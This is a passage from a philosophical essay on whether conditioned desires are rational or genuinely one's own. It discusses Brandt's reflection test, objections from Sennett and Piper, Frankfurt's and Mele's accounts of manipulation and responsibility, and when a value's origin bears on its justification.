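The American philosopher Richard Brandt thought that a similar process could show whether a desire is rational. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts, and irrational otherwise. He named this process cognitive psychotherapy, though it is not a treatment that therapists offer. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt allowed only reflection on information and ruled out evaluative language, rewards, punishments, the influence of someone's prestige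 and artificially induced states such as relaxation, because any of these could bring in values from outside.

Velleman (1988) describes the test in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*. A person may use logic, the science of the day and other facts supported by publicly available evidence, and she must think about each piece of information that would affect particular desires. Brandt was mainly interested in desires for ends. He counted a desire as intrinsic if it would persist when the person ignored its object's likely consequences.

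The idea behind the test is attractive because, as Loeb (1995) observes, when people want something different after learning more, the new information often seems to have improved their desires. Brandt went further and proposed that philosophers could replace "good" with "rationally desired" without losing anything important.

Suppose Tom's father sneered whenever anyone mentioned plumbers. At thirty, Tom likes mending things and finds his office job dull, but the thought of becoming a plumber repels him. He isn't worried about the pay or what his father would say. How could he find out whether his aversion is rational?

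In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper describes three kinds of unlearning that Brandt's test relies on. One is inhibition, which is much like extinction. Tom repeatedly thinks about plumbing, and no sneer follows. If the thought's value starts at −10, it will rise towards zero but never become positive.

In counterconditioning, he connects plumbing with something pleasant. Under Brandt's rules, the pleasant thing must be a fact about the work, such as how relieved a family is when their heating comes back on. If that thought is worth 5 and each repetition corrects a fifth of the prediction error, the value of plumbing rises from −10 towards 5 and passes zero at about the fifth repetition.

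Piper considers discrimination the most important of the three for Brandt's argument. It means noticing differences between things one has lumped together. Perhaps the sneering began because Tom's uncle, a plumber, cheated his customers. Tom can remind himself that other plumbers differ from his uncle, and that he has heard contempt for plumbing but never tried the work himself.

If these reflections would make the aversion fade, Brandt would call it irrational. But Tom might also think about blocked sewers and midnight call-outs, and find he dislikes the idea as much as ever. Brandt would then call the aversion rational, although it began with his father's scorn. So under Brandt's test, a desire is irrational if it lasts only because the person hasn't thought properly about the facts, whether or not it began with conditioning.

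The psychology behind the test is less reliable than Brandt needed. In the experiments described earlier, likings often survived extinction, and extinguished responses could return in their old setting. Tom's aversion might disappear while he reflects at home and come back at his father's dinner table. Brandt's definition doesn't make clear whether the aversion would then count as having survived reflection.

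### Whether surviving the test is enough

A desire might survive knowledge of the facts only because it is stubborn. Brandt accepted that people learn some desires so firmly in childhood that nothing will extinguish them, and that these count as rational by his definition. Sennett gives the example of an alcoholic who has lost his job, family and friends but still can't control his drinking. He knows all the facts and they don't change his desire to drink, so Brandt would have to call it rational. Sennett considers this about as clear a case of irrationality as one could find.

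Brandt could reply that by "rational" he meant only "not irrational", but a word that means so little is a poor substitute for "good". He could also say that the alcoholic acts irrationally, since drinking deprives him of other things he wants more, even if information can't remove the desire itself. Sennett suggests three categories instead of two. Desires that weaken under reflection would be irrational, those that reflection creates or strengthens would be rational, and those it doesn't affect would be non-rational. The third category would include the alcoholic's craving and many of the values people learn early and never lose.

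Too many desires might also fail the test. Brandt saw that almost any learned liking, such as a love of Christmas carols or affection for one's mother, might shrink a little if someone kept reminding herself how its object differs from whatever first made it pleasant. A woman who loves carols because they came with presents could repeatedly tell herself that a carol is not a present. Piper points out that if the mere possibility that this might weaken her love of carols made it irrational, nearly every conditioned desire would be irrational too.

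Brandt's best answer was that a desire is irrational only to the extent that such reflection would actually diminish it. If the woman would love carols just as much after a hundred reminders, her love of them is not irrational. Piper objects that "would actually" is no improvement on "conceivably could", since both concern a situation that hasn't happened. This seems too strict. We can imagine both salt and a diamond dissolving in a glass of water, but only the salt would dissolve, and that is true even if nobody ever puts either in the glass. Piper has a stronger objection, which is that if Brandt had to wait and see which desires fade, he could not say in advance that benevolent ones are rational, as he wanted to.

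Even when a desire fades after someone thinks about the facts, the facts may not have discredited it. A volunteer at a field hospital might repeatedly and vividly imagine the wounds she will have to dress until she no longer wants to go. Everything she imagined was true and relevant, but she may have lost her nerve rather than recognized a mistake. If she had pictured the patients' recovery as vividly, she might have become more eager to go. A common objection to theories like Brandt's is that the same information can move people differently depending on how they picture it, and no way of picturing it is clearly the right one.

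Reflecting on a desire's origins can also strengthen the desire. Piper imagines someone who grew up poor and wants to be rich. Thinking about his childhood may only make him prouder of his money. She concludes that Brandt's test distinguishes healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones. In another of her examples, an adult who drank condensed milk as a baby craves it whenever he needs comfort, and neglects his friends. It would do him good to notice that milk and comfort are different, but a therapist could tell him so without a theory of rationality.

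Sennett's most serious objection is that drugs, rewards and punishments change desires, just as facts do. If a desire's response to information shows whether it is rational, a behaviourist could say that its response to punishment shows that it is merely a conditioned habit. We can explain why evidence has a special place in changing beliefs, since a drug that alters a belief interferes with the normal way of forming one. Brandt needed a similar explanation for desires but did not give one.

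Tom's aversion seems to include an assumption that there is something contemptible about plumbers, and facts can count against that assumption. A love of carols may involve no assumptions about the world, in which case it is unclear what information could count against it. The test therefore works best on desires that depend on beliefs, including beliefs the person has never put into words.

### Values that someone else installed

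Anna might stay generous after learning every fact, and her generosity might still seem to be her parents' value rather than hers. People once thought something similar about Mill. His friend John Sterling told him that he and others had seen Mill as a "made" man who could only repeat the opinions stamped on him. Sterling changed his mind after hearing Mill argue about Wordsworth, because he saw that the poems "belonged" to Mill as much as to himself. He based this judgment on how Mill cared about the poems at the time.

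Harry Frankfurt thought that this is the right way to judge. If a person acts on a desire he wholeheartedly endorses, then for his moral responsibility "it really does not matter how he got that way". Frankfurt added one condition, that the person's desires and attitudes fit together reasonably well. Otherwise, he said, they are not genuinely the person's own. Unlike Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who hates his craving, Anna approves of her generosity, and it fits the rest of her life, so on Frankfurt's view the praise she received at four is irrelevant.

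Taylor Cyr calls this a "structuralist" account because it makes responsibility depend only on how a person's desires are arranged when she acts. The usual objection is that a brainwasher could produce the same arrangement. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, imagines an exceptionally kind woman who has worked hard to become kind. One night, without her consent, manipulators replace her values with those of a ruthless killer. The next morning she acts on her new values without reservation. She seems to meet Frankfurt's conditions, but many people feel she is not responsible for what she does that morning.

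Frankfurt's defenders might say that the new values would not fit the rest of her mind. She would still remember her friends, and her affection for them might conflict with those values. But the manipulators could change that affection too. The more they change, the easier it is to doubt that the killer is the same woman. If she isn't, the kind woman is not responsible, because she no longer exists. Mele's example is most convincing when enough of the kind woman remains for us to say that the manipulators did this to her.

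Generalizing from the example, Mele holds that a person is not responsible for an act if three conditions are met. First, for years she had values that would have kept her from even wanting to do it, and she was responsible for having them. Second, recent manipulation she did not agree to suddenly reversed those values. Third, her new values leave her unable to act otherwise, or able to do so only because of other values the manipulators gave her.

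He requires only that a responsible person's history not include a certain kind of interference, so she need not have chosen her values. He considers Athena, who is created by magic as an adult with a full set of beliefs and values and the power to drop any of them. He isn't sure such a being is possible, but if she is, she might be responsible for her very first act, although she has no past.

Not every implanted change removes responsibility. In another of Mele's examples, Phil has long believed on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons reverse this belief overnight, and the next day he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does at weekends. Few people would deny him credit for it, since he would have helped even without the operation.

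These arguments are about responsibility for actions, which is not quite the same as whether a value is one's own. Someone could be responsible for an act that she now thinks was out of character. But we hesitate to blame the kind woman because she had made herself into a different sort of person and other people undid her work, and the killer's values seem not to belong to her for the same reason.

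### How upbringing differs from manipulation

Anna did not consent to her parents' praise either. They chose what she should care about before she could understand what they were doing, and if the praise worked, she came to care about it. It is not obvious why this is better than what the manipulators did in one night.

Mele's condition doesn't apply to Anna, because at four she had no long-standing values to reverse. But the condition describes only one way people can fail to be responsible, so this doesn't prove that her generosity is her own. If a company secretly conditioned children from birth to be loyal to it, the condition wouldn't apply to them either, and most people would hesitate to call the loyalty the children's own.

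Mele discusses the case of Mike, a little rascal whose values manipulators replace overnight with those of a nice boy. The next morning, Mike is kind to a playmate. The philosopher Michael McKenna argues that a child who is only just becoming responsible for anything has his starting values by luck, so it can't matter how he got them. Mele answers by reversing the example. If manipulators gave a nice boy called Mickey the rascal's values, it would seem unfair to blame him for being unkind the next day. Mickey had already learned from the results of his actions and changed his behaviour, so he had contributed a little to the values that the manipulators erased.

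This reply points to a real difference. Anna took part in her own upbringing, whereas Mickey was asleep and had no chance to respond. Anna could notice that her parents praised her for sharing, try keeping the toys instead, see another child cry and decide which she preferred. The experiments on evaluative conditioning suggest that people rarely pick up likings from pairings they don't notice, so a child has some opportunity to react to what is happening.

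Speed matters because it affects whether a person can respond, but it can't be the whole difference, since the company's loyalty programme took years. The programme seems wrong because the company would also have to stop the children from finding out anything that might weaken their loyalty. Some philosophers who share Mele's general view say that manipulation bypasses a person's ability to assess her values and keep or reject them. A four-year-old has little of this ability to bypass, but her parents can still help it develop or prevent it from developing.

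Garnett (2015), in *Freedom and Indoctrination*, also thinks philosophers should look at ordinary cases. He argues that a kind of freedom he calls social autonomy explains what is wrong with everyday indoctrination, and that it also explains the stranger examples. Starting with ordinary cases is promising because we know much more about strict schools and closed communities than about imagined surgeons who replace people's values overnight.

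If the ability to reconsider is what matters, the case for calling Anna's generosity her own rests mainly on what happened after the praise. At nineteen, among people who disagreed with one another, she thought about whether generosity was right, and she could have given it up. A critic could object that her parents had shaped the mind she did this thinking with, but everyone's mind is shaped by other people. A child whom nobody influenced would not have freer values, and might have hardly any. If people owned only the values they chose without relying on anything they had learned, nobody would own any values, even those they reached by careful argument.

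Time may also matter in the kind woman's case. Mele's condition covers only very recent manipulation. If she lived with her new values for twenty years, had many chances to reconsider them and kept them, it would be harder to say that they were still the manipulators' and not hers. But the condition doesn't specify when they would have become hers, and if a value removed any wish to reconsider it, she might never have a real chance to do so.

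### False, irrational or not one's own

Someone who says "You only believe in that because your parents rewarded you for it" could mean that the value is false or unjustified, that holding it is irrational, or that it isn't really the person's own. A conditioned origin bears on each of these claims differently.

A conditioned origin can't show that a value is false. A child may learn that seven eights are fifty-six because her teacher gives out gold stars, but it is still true. Rejecting a claim merely because of how someone came to accept it is the genetic fallacy. Arguing that generosity is worthless because someone learned it through praise commits this fallacy. If values can't be true or false, as some philosophers think, their origins can't show them to be false either.

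An origin can, however, show that someone lacks a good reason for what she believes. Take the political cause that came to appeal to Anna because of her friends' welcome. If the way it feels is her only reason for thinking it right, she should ask how likely it was to feel that way if it were wrong. Suppose she starts out thinking that the cause is as likely to be right as wrong. Then:

probability that it is right, given that it feels right = a / (a + b)

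where a is the chance that it would feel right if it were right, and b is the chance that it would feel right if it were wrong. Her friends would have made either side's cause appealing, so a and b might both be 0.9. The answer is 0.9 / 1.8 = 0.5, exactly where she started. Her feeling is no evidence at all. It would be a mistake to conclude that the cause is wrong, but she needs some other reason to think it right.

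The same calculation can support a conditioned value. Suppose Anna's parents watched what happened when children shared, and tended to praise only what did some good. If they would have praised sharing with probability 0.9 if it was worth doing and 0.3 if it wasn't, and their praise is what makes it feel right to her, the probability that sharing is worth doing is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. Her feeling is some evidence that sharing is worth doing because it reflects her parents' judgment, even if she has forgotten the praise.

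So the argument from origins is fair when a person has only the feeling to go on and whatever produced the feeling would have produced it whether or not it was right. It becomes a fallacy when the critic ignores the person's other reasons. Those reasons may seem convincing partly because of earlier rewards, as Byrnes's account of moral argument implies, but that worry applies to all values, including ones people copied or are genetically disposed to. To single out Anna's, a critic would have to show that her parents' praise was a worse guide than whatever produced the critic's own values.

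A value's origin has even less to do with whether it is irrational, if Brandt was roughly right about what irrationality is. On his account, Tom's aversion to plumbing is irrational if it depends on his not thinking about what the work is like. He can't find out whether it does just by remembering his father's sneers, but the memory does give him a reason to check, because his father would have sneered however satisfying the work was.

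A value's history can matter most when we ask whether the value is a person's own. Someone who went through aversion therapy under threat of prison, and came out disgusted by something he had loved, would have good reason to deny that the disgust was his own, because other people forced it on him and overrode what he cared about. That objection would be just as strong if they had used surgery or drugs instead of conditioning.

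Knowing where a feeling came from need not spoil it. Mill made a related point to a friend who loved poetry but thought that developing feelings through the imagination only encouraged illusions. He said that a person can feel the full beauty of a sunset cloud and still know that it is water vapour. Anna can likewise care about generosity and still know about the praise. The comparison fails for Tom because despising plumbers may well involve a mistake about them, while finding a cloud beautiful doesn't require being wrong about what it is made of.

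A value or attitude can also be a person's own and still be unjustified. A man schooled under the Nazis might still hate Jews at eighty, after sixty years in which he could have read, travelled and changed his mind. By then the hatred is his, and he is responsible for acting on it. But his schooling would have taught him to hate Jews whatever they were like, so the strength of his feeling gives him no reason to believe they deserve it.
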